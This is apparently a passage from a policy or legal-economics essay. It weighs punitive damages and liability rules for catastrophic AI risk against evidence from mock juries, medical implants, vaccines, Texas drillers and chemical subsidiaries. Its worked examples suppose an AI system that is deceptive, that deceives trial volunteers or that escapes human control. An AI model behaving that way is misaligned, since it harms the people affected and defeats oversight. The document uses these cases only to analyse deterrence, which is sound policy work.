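Under the multiplier rule, an award should rise as the injurer's chance of having to pay falls. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, tested whether people apply this rule without instruction. They gave 699 people in Phoenix three injury cases, each with $200,000 in compensatory damages, and told them that companies compensate victims in only one in 100, one in ten or one in five similar situations.

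| Chance that the company pays | Punitive damages under the multiplier rule | Typical award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $0.89 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $0.97 million |
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1.01 million |

The small differences between the typical awards (geometric means, which are lower than the ordinary averages) were not statistically significant. People gave slightly more than the rule requires when the company was fairly likely to pay, but less than a twentieth of what it requires when the company was very unlikely to pay. If only one dangerous AI release in 100 leads to a lawsuit, jurors who behaved the same way would set the award far too low.

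People who know the economic theory of deterrence may still reject it. Schkade and colleagues surveyed 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where the required courses teach this theory. About 84% disagreed with a judge who canceled punitive damages because the victim had been certain to sue. Three-quarters also opposed higher tax penalties in a state with fewer tax inspectors.

Written instructions do not solve the problem either. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (2001), Viscusi asked 353 people eligible for jury service to apply a punitive damages formula to a series of cases. Few reached the right figure. When the materials included a demand from the plaintiff's lawyer or news of similar awards, people tended to base their answer on that number instead of the formula. In Viscusi's *How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* (2002), mock jurors were unwilling or unable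 to follow model instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

Weil's formula is harder to apply than the one Viscusi tested, since it requires estimates of catastrophic harm and elasticity as well as arithmetic. A legislature that adopted it would do better to have jurors decide the individual facts and a judge do the calculation. This would keep jurors from making arithmetic mistakes, but they could still base their estimates on whatever number a lawyer suggested.

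Jurors may also ignore the harm that a large award does. Schkade and colleagues describe an experiment by Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov on injuries from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would lead companies to make safer products. In the other, it would lead the company to stop making the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both. A jury that thinks this way would not lower an award to keep a useful AI system available, so a subsidy or a legal limit would have to account for any external benefit.

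### Hindsight and small probabilities

After an accident, people tend to think someone should have seen it coming. Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes an experiment in which some participants decided whether a railroad should take a risk and others judged the same decision after an accident. Mock jurors asked beforehand favored taking the risk, but those who knew about the accident called the decision reckless and awarded punitive damages. Judges were more consistent, though other experiments have found hindsight bias in judges too.

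Hindsight makes a finding of recklessness more likely, but its effect on the size of a near-miss award is less clear. Schkade and colleagues warn that hindsight could also lead jurors to award too little, by making it seem that the lawsuit was likely all along.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being deceptive when its developer releases it. A deceptive system will injure someone and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. At release, the expected catastrophic harm is 0.1 × 0.02 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. After the injury, jurors know that the system was deceptive. If they cannot disregard this, they will estimate the chance of catastrophe at 2% and set the award at $20 billion.

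In this case, $20 billion is the right amount. The developer had only about a one-in-ten chance of facing a lawsuit, so the multiplier rule also turns the $2 billion into $20 billion. Jurors who judge the risk with hindsight and ignore the multiplier make two mistakes that cancel out. Reformers who corrected only one of these mistakes could therefore make awards worse. The award would be ten times too low if jurors ignored hindsight but still left out the multiplier, and ten times too high if a judge applied the multiplier to an estimate already inflated by hindsight.

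The railroad experiment also differs from a near-miss case because the people who judged the railroad knew that the accident had happened, whereas a near-miss jury knows that the catastrophe did not. Hindsight could make the injury seem inevitable and the catastrophe seem far-fetched.

*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson 2003) describes another of Viscusi's experiments, which tested how people respond to very unlikely disasters. In all four versions, an airline declined to spend $2,000 to repair a cargo door, which then caused an accident. In one version, the accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening and did $15,000 of property damage. In another, it had a one-in-a-million chance and did $1.5 billion of harm, including 290 deaths. The other two fell in between. The expected loss was always $1,500, less than the cost of the repair.

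By the economic standard, none of the mock jurors should have awarded punitive damages, but 84% did. The share was 74% to 78% when the accident only damaged property and about 95% when it killed people, although the fatal accidents were much less likely. Of about 90 judges who read the same cases, 30% awarded punitive damages overall and 69% when 290 people died.

Feigenson doubts that all of these people were mistaken. The repair cost only $500 more than the expected loss, and a juror might reasonably think a company should spend somewhat more than the expected loss to protect lives. But a jury that followed this principle would award more than Weil's proposal calls for.

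These jurors reacted to deaths that had happened and gave little weight to how unlikely they had been. Jurors might set an award as if an AI catastrophe had been quite likely if a lawyer could make it feel as real as those deaths, or leave it out if they dismissed it as speculation. Viscusi notes that people tend to overestimate small risks of death, such as the risk from botulism. For a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the correct charge was about $80 billion. A jury that rounded the chance down to zero would charge nothing, and one that treated it as one in a thousand would charge $80 trillion.

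### New products and written risk estimates

Viscusi also asked state judges to choose, on behalf of a drug company, between two drugs used in medical scans. The old drug had a well-established risk of killing one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. For every 3 million patients, the old drug would kill about 30 and the new one about 20, yet 57% of the judges preferred the old drug. They explained that companies attract less blame for familiar hazards than for new ones.

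*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites this experiment as one reason liability might discourage new products. The experiment suggests that an AI system could attract more blame than the older method it replaced, even if the AI system was safer on average. The estimate of one in 150,000 already took the uncertainty about the new drug into account, so that uncertainty was no reason for extra blame. But the judges were choosing a product, not setting damages, so the experiment does not show how much a dislike of novelty would add to an award.

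A company that measures its risks may also pay more in punitive damages than one that does not. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi gave almost 500 people a case about a car accident. In some versions, the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the value of the lives it would save. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. When the company had placed a higher value on life, as government agencies do, participants imposed a larger penalty, apparently because they used that value as a starting point.

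Viscusi sees the same reaction in real verdicts. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analyzed the cost of preventing such fires. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a child died when a minivan's rear door opened. Chrysler had calculated that a better latch would cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for new tools.

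This is a particular danger for AI developers, because Weil's proposal relies on evaluators to estimate the chance and cost of a catastrophe before release. An internal report that put the risk at 0.2% would give a plaintiff's lawyer evidence of recklessness and a figure on which to base a damages request, while a developer that had never looked for the risk would have no such report. Unless courts give credit for honest estimates, large awards could discourage developers from making the estimates that courts need to set awards correctly.

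### From the verdict to the payment

Mock trials leave out much of what happens in court. Vidmar objects that the cases in these experiments were very short, favored the plaintiff, and omitted the lower figure a defense lawyer would normally suggest. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* adds that results may not carry over to real trials if the materials omit cross-examination. At a trial over an AI near-miss, the developer's experts would attack the catastrophe estimate, which could lower the award considerably.

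Some experiments could reveal only one kind of error. Feigenson discusses one in which Hastie, Schkade and Payne gave mock juries four cases where real courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages, and 58% of the juries voted to award them. None of the cases called for punitive damages, so the juries could not err by being too lenient. In two of the four cases, the trial judges had also thought punitive damages were appropriate.

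Real juries are much more restrained. The RAND Corporation found that juries in four American counties awarded punitive damages in only 2% to 7% of the civil cases that reached a verdict between 1985 and 1994. Vidmar and Mary Rose found that the median of 270 punitive awards in Florida was 0.7 times the compensatory damages, or 0.8 times in product liability cases. At that rate, the victims in Weil's clinical trial would receive $8 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion, and k would be about 0.01. Few of the Florida cases can have involved a risk of catastrophe, but they show how far jurors would have to depart from their usual awards.

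Judges and appeals courts then reduce many of the largest awards. Two Alabama juries heard identical claims against BMW before the same judge, and one awarded $4 million in punitive damages while the other awarded none. The Alabama Supreme Court cut the $4 million to $2 million, but the US Supreme Court still found the award excessive, calling its 500 to 1 ratio to compensatory damages "breathtaking". Vidmar cites an earlier finding by Viscusi that plaintiffs in product liability cases eventually received only 29% of the punitive damages that juries awarded. State limits also reduce the size of punitive awards, though *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (McMichael and Viscusi, 2017) found that they do not affect how often courts grant them.

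Federal judges can reduce a jury's award but cannot increase it, and state judges rarely increase punitive damages. So even if erratic juries set awards that are right on average, the average could end up too low after courts reduce the high awards and leave the low ones unchanged.

The US Supreme Court has since suggested that punitive damages should usually be less than ten times compensatory damages. In the clinical trial, a multiplier of nine would allow $90 million in punitive damages and set k at about 0.05, the point below which the developer in the safety-spending model spends nothing on safety. A higher multiplier has some precedent. In 1993, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused millions of dollars of harm, though that is far less than an AI catastrophe would cause.

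Giving the decision to judges might not change the typical award much. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues compared judges with juries in 45 large American counties in 1996 and found no substantial difference in how often they awarded punitive damages or in the usual ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, though juries' awards ranged more widely.

Most lawsuits settle, and mock trials cannot show how large the settlements would be. A developer that feared a $20 billion verdict might pay far more than $90 million to avoid a trial, even if it expected an appeals court to reduce the award. Under current law, though, awards for AI near-misses seem much more likely to be too low than too high, because the biases that raise awards would have to raise them roughly twentyfold to make them large enough. If a legislature removed the limit on the ratio, as Weil's proposal requires, the limit would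 no longer protect against excessive awards, and the outcome would depend much more on which expert's number the jury started from.

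## Evidence from industries where liability rose or fell

If legislatures lifted the limits that now keep punitive awards small, AI developers could face much larger damages. Critics of American tort law expect heavy liability to stop useful products. In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter wrote that US product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation," and many legal scholars agree. Only a few studies have tested the claim on large samples, and their results conflict.

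### Why liability can raise or lower innovation

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to show why the effect could go either way. A company sells an old product and is considering whether to develop a new one. A product earns a profit of b before liability and has a probability r of injuring someone, which would cost the company H. The company's chance of developing the new product is

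x = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN) × H

where N stands for the new product and O for the old one. Higher liability encourages the company to develop products that are safer than its current ones and discourages it from developing riskier ones.

Suppose the old product earns $30 million and has a 10% chance of causing an injury, while the new one would earn $40 million and have a 5% chance. Given its research costs, the company raises its chance of success by one percentage point for every extra $1 million of profit that success would bring. In the table, the company can also withdraw a product that loses money, which it cannot do in the original model.

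| Cost of an injury to the company | Profit from the old product | Profit from the new product | Chance of developing the new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $40 million | 10% |
| $100 million | $20 million | $35 million | 15% |
| $300 million | None | $25 million | 25% |
| $600 million | Withdrawn | $10 million | 10% |
| $800 million | Withdrawn | None | None |

Up to $300 million, more liability makes research more attractive because it reduces the old product's profit faster than the new one's. Above that, the company has already withdrawn the old product, so more liability only makes the new one less profitable.

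The amount of research is therefore a poor guide to whether liability is set correctly. If an injury does $100 million of harm, the calibration ratio, k, is 1 in the second row and 3 in the third. The third row has more research, but the extra research costs more than it is worth.

### Where liability and research rose together

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found a similar pattern in 1993 when they compared large American manufacturers' liability insurance costs with their research spending between 1980 and 1984. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research. At the average level, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%. At very high levels, higher liability costs went with less research spending. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, which makes sense if companies were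 redesigning their products to be safer.

This was a comparison between companies rather than a natural experiment, so causation could run the other way. Inventive companies may attract more lawsuits because their products are new. Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs, and accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. The data also stop just before the mid-1980s, when liability insurance became much more expensive and some insurers refused to provide it.

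Galasso and Luo read the result as evidence that liability usually promotes innovation. Viscusi puts more weight on the reversal and concludes that very large awards lead companies to cancel new products or withdraw existing ones. The reversal is more relevant to catastrophe-sized awards than the rest of the finding, but it is based on the same correlations.

Between 1985 and 2005, some American states capped the damages that courts could award for pain and suffering, which reduced what doctors had to pay for malpractice. Galasso and Luo compared medical device patents in states with and without these caps. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that the caps reduced patenting by about 14%. They attribute the drop to doctors buying fewer devices to protect themselves from lawsuits once they had less to fear.

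Two other results support this explanation. The effect was much larger in surgery and orthopedics, where patients often sue, than in dentistry and optics, where they seldom do. The caps also had no effect on patents for nonmedical measuring instruments, which suggests that states with caps had not become less inventive in general.

The lost inventions may not have been worth much. Doctors sometimes buy safer equipment that offers patients little benefit, and the caps did not reduce the number of patents in the highest-quality group. The study concerns the liability of people who use a technology, so its closest parallel in AI would be a hospital that buys monitoring software because it fears lawsuits over its diagnostic AI.

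Patents are also a poor measure of whether people were safer. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that links several liability reforms, including caps on the same kind of damages, to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding car accidents, between 1981 and 2000. If both studies are right, the caps reduced the number of new medical devices but still saved lives. However, states chose when to adopt their reforms, and neither study can fully rule out that other differences between the states explain its results.

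### When suppliers left the implant market

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons then discovered that its implants were breaking apart and damaging bone, and many lawsuits drove the company into bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes what happened next.

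DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over jaw implants, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced a similar wave of lawsuits at about the same time.

DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials for any permanent implant, including heart valves and other devices unrelated to the jaw cases. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had also stopped by 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the suppliers that kept selling wanted customers to promise to cover their legal costs and prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

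Galasso and Luo explain these decisions with a model of a supplier that serves one small, risky market and many safer ones. Suppose the most that any implant maker would pay for a unit of plastic is $100. Without liability, the supplier charges $50 and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit brings an expected liability cost of $50, the supplier charges $75 and only a quarter buy. If that cost is $100 or more, the supplier cannot make a profit at any price implant makers would pay, so it leaves the market. An industry study estimated that implants brought in one dollar for every $20,000 that polymer suppliers earned elsewhere, so the suppliers lost almost nothing by leaving.

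#### The effect on new devices

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the products had failed. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. If the earlier gap between them had stayed the same, implant categories would have averaged 1.54 patents a year each from 1990 onward. The actual average was 0.56 lower, or 36% less. The shortfall grew as more suppliers left, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in 1990. Patenting of the plastics used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont.

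Two findings suggest that the shortage of materials was an important cause of the decline in implant research after Vitek's failure, though they do not prove that it explains the whole decline. The number of implant operations did not fall relative to other procedures, as it might have if patients had become afraid of implants. American companies' implant patents also fell more than those of foreign companies. Implant makers' fear of lawsuits would not easily explain that difference, because foreign companies faced the same American customers and courts but could buy more easily from foreign suppliers.

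Some companies might also have moved their research from implants to other devices, in which case the comparison overstates the lost innovation. Galasso and Luo estimate that such shifts explain at most 17% of the effect. Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new high-risk implants fell by about half in their preferred estimate, so the decline was not limited to patents that might never have become products.

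Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $11.9 billion a year for pacemakers, cardiac catheters, and artificial hips and knees. If hospitals had been much slower to adopt the new devices, the cost would have been $4.1 billion. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times DuPont's average yearly legal bill, though other suppliers also faced lawsuits.

Both figures are rough. They use hospital data from 2009 to 2015 to value devices from the early 1990s, and they do not fully count the injuries that the lost devices might have caused. Some of those devices may have been dangerous, because a supplier that refuses to sell to anyone blocks bad implants as well as good ones.

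About $10.6 billion of the $11.9 billion would have gone to patients, doctors and hospitals, and only $1.2 billion to the device makers as profit. The suppliers that made the decision would have received even less. This is an extreme case of the external benefits that Ramakrishnan cites as an objection to strict liability for AI.

#### The 1998 exemption

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of materials and components for implants from liability. Suppliers lose the exemption if they take part in designing, testing or making the implant, or if the material itself is defective. Legal doctrines already gave suppliers similar protection, and DuPont had won its trials, but only after years of expense. The new law let suppliers ask a court to dismiss a case early. By 2016 they had invoked it in five cases and won all of them.

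Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the law passed. The law may not have been the only cause, because device makers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering them better legal protection. Patenting did not then rise above its old level to make up for the missing years, which suggests that most of the lost inventions were never made.

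The episode shows that legislatures may be slow to correct excessive liability. Opponents in the Senate blocked reform bills in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed a broader one in 1996. Eight years passed between Vitek's bankruptcy and the new law, and the recovery took several more years.

### What happens while a company is being sued

The implant study measures the fear of lawsuits among companies that had mostly not been sued. Another study by Galasso and Luo, published in final form in 2026, looks at companies facing lawsuits over their own products. It follows 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in large groups of federal lawsuits totaling 215,483 cases.

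In a year without active litigation, a company had a 37% chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new device in one of the affected categories. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications began to return to their earlier level around the second year after it ended. Applications from other companies selling the same type of device also fell, by about half as much.

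The defendants still introduced as many new products as before in closely related categories, and slightly more in other parts of the same medical specialty. Their patenting did not fall either, and a larger share of the patents they filed during the lawsuits dealt with safety.

The companies seem to have kept inventing but delayed selling the results. The slowdown lasted as long as the lawsuits did, whether that was four years or ten, so the time needed to design a safer device cannot fully explain it. Galasso and Luo suggest that companies feared a redesign would help plaintiffs argue that the original product was defective, an explanation they also heard from people in the industry.

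Lawsuits are more common where products are failing, and failing products might slow innovation with or without a lawsuit. To deal with this, Galasso and Luo use two accidents of regulation:

- Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers file injury and malfunction reports in a database that the public could not see. It eventually held 5.8 million reports. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, while hidden ones had no such effect, so two equally troubled products could face very different legal risks.
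- In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were largely exempt from lawsuits under state law. Litigation over these devices then fell compared with other high-risk devices.

Both comparisons suggest that litigation reduces new product applications by more than 40%. However, when Galasso and Luo ran a stricter test that allowed for separate trends in each company's most closely related products, the estimated effect halved and was only weakly significant.

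Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reported injuries and deaths than earlier ones, and injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of all their reported problems. But the data do not show how many patients used each device, so fewer reports could mean that a device was safer or that fewer doctors chose it. The sample also consists of large companies that could survive years of litigation, so it provides little evidence about start-ups.

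### Childhood vaccines

Vaccines protect people who never receive them, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others. The makers are not paid for that protection, but in the early 1980s they faced growing liability for rare side effects. The main target of lawsuits was DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Lawsuits against its three makers rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984, according to figures cited in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023).

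In 1984 a dose of DTP vaccine cost $2.80. Plaintiffs that year demanded $1.3 billion, more than 20 times the vaccine's annual sales, according to figures quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). That is at least $56 for every dose sold. Defendants usually pay much less than plaintiffs demand, but a company deciding whether to stay in such a small market could not know how much less it would pay.

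Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) also describes two 1984 verdicts that rested on the theory that American vaccine policy, which manufacturers did not set, should have been different. By 1986, the United States had only two makers of the DTP vaccine and one each for the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Lawsuits contributed, but production costs were also rising and vaccines earned less than other drugs. A National Academies committee warned that fear of liability was deterring production while the country depended on a single supplier for many vaccines.

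Manning (1996) estimates that, because of the change in liability, about 1 million fewer children were properly immunized against polio, diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis by 1985. Among these studies, this is the clearest example of liability harming people outside the transaction.

#### The 1986 law

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Since 1988, people injured by a covered vaccine have had to seek compensation from a federal fund first and can sue the manufacturer only in limited circumstances. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The tax was initially $4.56 for DTP, $4.44 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and $0.29 for the oral polio vaccine.

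The tax on the DTP vaccine exceeded the vaccine's 1984 price, yet production of the covered vaccines increased. Manufacturers could evidently tolerate a large charge if they knew the amount in advance. They may also have expected to pay less under the new system than in court, so it is unclear how much of the law's benefit came from predictability alone.

The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that one manufacturer, Connaught, had cut its DTP price by 59% since 1987, mainly because it expected fewer lawsuits. Thirty plaintiffs had dropped their cases against it and applied to the fund. But the threat of lawsuits did not disappear immediately. Another manufacturer, Lederle, had spent $48 million on settlements in three years, and 50 people had chosen to keep suing it. The Supreme Court did not rule until 2011, by six votes to two, that the law blocks claims that a vaccine's design was defective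 (ABA Journal, *Vaccine Design Defect Claims in State Courts Are Pre-Empted by Federal Law*).

Kim and colleagues tested the law's effect by comparing the four types of vaccine it covered with types it did not, from 1980 to 1995. They also studied what happened when Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began paying for hepatitis B and flu vaccines. Both policies increased production, but paying for vaccines had an effect three to six times as large as protecting their makers from lawsuits did. Only the Medicare policy clearly led to more clinical trials.

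An earlier study by the economist Amy Finkelstein also found that greater demand leads to more research. After three policies encouraged the use of existing vaccines, the number of clinical trials for new vaccines rose 2.5-fold.

Only four types were covered, so any other event that affected one of them in those years could distort the comparison. The tax also offset part of the benefit to manufacturers. Even so, the result complicates the claim that the 1986 law revived the vaccine market. The law seems to have kept existing vaccines in production but done little to bring in new ones. The result also supports Weil's argument for paying directly for external benefits, since a subsidy did more here than relief from liability.

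### How much applies to AI

The implant case is the closest parallel. A foundation model is a large AI model that can do many different tasks, and other companies build their own products on it, much as device makers used DuPont's plastics. Galasso and Luo expect a general supplier to abandon a risky use under three conditions:

- The supplier is rich and has many other markets.
- Many of its customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if they lost a large lawsuit.
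- The risks are too uncertain for the two sides to agree on who should bear them, or for the customers to insure fully.

All three seem to apply to foundation models. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo add that the market for insuring AI liability may barely exist in the technology's early years, because insurers have so little data on accidents. A developer that earns little from medical start-ups could therefore ban medical uses of its model after one expensive lawsuit, even if it won. Its own research would continue as before, so judging the effect of liability by the leading developers' progress would miss most of the loss.

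AI developers have more to lose than DuPont did if the risky use is a major part of their business. A developer whose customers are mostly programmers might readily stop offering medical advice, but it would be reluctant to stop offering help with programming. Liability for a major use is more likely to make a developer raise prices and do more safety work than withdraw, unless the expected awards exceed what that use can earn.

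#### A narrower exemption

DuPont had no special knowledge of jaw surgery and no control over how Vitek designed its implants. An AI developer, by contrast, trains its model, can test it for dangerous behavior, and often runs it on its own computers, where it can monitor customers' use. In many cases the developer is best placed to prevent a catastrophe, so a complete exemption for model suppliers would remove liability where it could do the most good.

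The 1998 law protects suppliers only if their material is not defective. A similar compromise for AI would protect the developer when a hospital connects a sound model to the wrong patient records, but not in Weil's clinical trial example, where the model itself deceived the volunteers. This would weaken deterrence of catastrophes only slightly, since integration mistakes are usually not evidence of whether a model might escape human control. Courts would still have to decide which failures came from the model, and developers would need a way to get weak cases dismissed early.

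#### Withdrawing from the uses that reveal danger

With jaw implants, a supplier that stopped selling also stopped contributing to the danger. A developer that withdraws a product to avoid punitive damages for near-misses may still contribute to it. Suppose a model carries $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm, almost all of it from its use as an autonomous programmer. The model has a 10% chance of causing a near-miss, but 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a small consumer service where failures are easy to notice.

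If each near-miss brings a $2 billion award, the developer expects to pay $200 million. Closing the consumer service reduces that to $40 million but leaves the catastrophe risk almost unchanged. The ratio k falls from 0.1 to 0.02, which is too low for the developer in the earlier safety-spending model to spend anything on safety. The public loses a useful service and the warnings it would have provided.

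#### Awards outside the range of the evidence

No award or settlement in these studies reflected a catastrophe that had not happened. Lawsuits over implants and vaccines concerned injuries that patients said they had already suffered, and DuPont's costs came from defending itself. Viscusi counts 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million in American courts by 2008. The $2 billion award in Weil's clinical trial example is 20 times that threshold. If the system's annual sales were $100 million, the award would also be 20 times sales. Plaintiffs demanded about the same multiple of annual sales from vaccine makers in 1984, but the developer in Weil's example would have to pay the award.

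A charge that large would probably make the developer withdraw the system, and whether that is a mistake depends on how dangerous the system is. Most of the products in the implant and vaccine cases were worth having, so liability that drove them off the market was clearly too high. A system that earns $100 million a year and carries $2 billion of expected harm might be better withdrawn, unless it has very large external benefits or its developer can make it much safer.

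The studies also measure the harm from excessive liability much better than the harm from too little. Researchers can count the patents that companies stopped filing and the children who missed their vaccinations, but not the catastrophes that liability prevented. Because none of these industries could have killed a large part of humanity, the studies provide almost no evidence about the harm that results when companies don't have to pay for the catastrophic risks they create.

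The vaccine fund is also hard to copy for AI. Officials could set a tax per dose because the government could observe injuries among millions of vaccinated children and adjust the rate. A similar tax on AI models would give developers the predictability that vaccine makers gained, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so an error in the rate could go uncorrected for years.

The device lawsuits suggest a more practical safeguard. A law that created punitive damages for near-misses could bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement as evidence against the developer, and could set a deadline for resolving the case. AI developers replace their models much faster than device makers replace their products, so a seven-year dispute would outlast many generations of a model. If a developer held back safer versions during that time for fear that they would be used as evidence against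 it, the lawsuit would prolong the danger that led to it.

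## Evidence from firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The implant and vaccine studies measured what society loses when companies fear too much liability. The best evidence on too little liability comes from companies that can leave others to pay for part of the harm they cause, through bankruptcy, a subsidiary with few assets or a legal cap. American lawmakers and judges have sometimes made this easier and sometimes harder, and economists have measured how safety changed.

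### The judgment-proof problem

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed how judgment-proof companies behave in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of a catastrophe that does harm H. If the developer has assets of A and faces strict liability, it chooses x to minimize

x + p(x) × min(A, H)

If A is smaller than H, the developer behaves as if the catastrophe would do only A of harm, and k falls to A/H. In the earlier model of safety spending, the $2 billion of expected harm could come from a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If there were no punitive damages but a court could still collect compensation after the catastrophe, a developer worth $500 billion would spend $230 million on safety instead of the correct $300 million. One worth $100 billion would spend $69 million, and one worth $50 billion or less would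 spend nothing.

These figures are for safety spending that makes the catastrophe less likely. If the spending only reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion, the developer worth $100 billion would gain nothing from it.

Such companies also have little reason to buy insurance. A developer worth $10 billion with the same 0.2% risk expects to lose $20 million, but a fair premium for covering the whole $1 trillion would be $2 billion, nearly all of which would go toward protecting other people.

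### Texas drillers

Texas requires oil and gas operators to plug wells that have stopped producing. If an operator goes bankrupt first, it leaves "orphan" wells that can pollute groundwater until the state plugs them. A 2001 state law required every operator to post a bond or buy insurance against such costs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used this law to test whether bankruptcy had been making small operators careless. Insurers based premiums on an operator's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

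The rule began to apply to each operator when it renewed its annual license, in a month the state had assigned, between March 2002 and February 2003. Operators could not choose when to comply, so Boomhower could compare those already subject to the rule with those not yet subject to it. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, shows the share of operators that left the industry each year.

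| Year starting in March | Smallest fifth of operators | Largest fifth | All operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.5% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| 2002 (rule takes effect) | 28.3% | 7.1% | 14.9% |
| 2003 | 8.4% | 4.3% | 5.5% |

The small operators with the worst environmental records left the market, and larger companies took over most of their production. Almost 16% of the leases held by the smallest three-fifths of operators changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9% in a normal year. Oil and gas output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of operators. Boomhower thinks some of the lost production may have done society more harm than good.

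Safety improved much more than output fell. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. Departing operators left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease. They left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Boomhower roughly estimates that each orphan well does $120,000 of damage, so the reduction amounts to almost $19 million less damage a year.

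Some of these results are better supported than others. The drop in violations is barely statistically significant, and the blowout records were too incomplete to show which operators had improved. Texas changed other drilling rules at about the same time, but most of those changes were procedural and unlikely to have affected safety.

The implant industry fared much worse when its suppliers left. In Texas, other companies were ready to take over the good wells, whereas implant makers had few other sources of plastic. The bond also covered damage that operators were causing, while DuPont's legal bills came from cases it won.

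### Parents and subsidiaries

Chemical companies provide a test in the opposite direction. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million per site. Some federal courts made a parent company pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's site if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the site.

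*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground and made 15% to 17% fewer production process changes to reduce pollution.

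The plants took less care, but their output and employment did not change measurably, so the weaker liability had no visible benefit to offset the extra pollution. Akey and Appel suggest that output did not change because the cost of controlling ground pollution often does not depend on how much a plant produces.

The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less able to pay their debts, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. Much of it also came from subsidiaries whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. When the Court heard the case, the share prices of the most exposed parents rose by about 1%, which suggests that investors valued the protection.

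A 5% to 9% increase is modest, but the ruling removed only one of several pressures on these plants, which still had to follow environmental regulations and could still lose their own assets. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a larger difference, with 39% more toxic emissions for each additional layer of companies between a parent and a plant. This is only a correlation, and companies may simply put their most polluting work in separate subsidiaries.

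An AI developer could release its riskiest systems through a subsidiary with few assets. A punitive award against that subsidiary would have little effect unless courts could also collect from the parent.

### The cap on nuclear liability

Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability on purpose. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor owners pay for accidents up to a cap, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of money:

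- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge.

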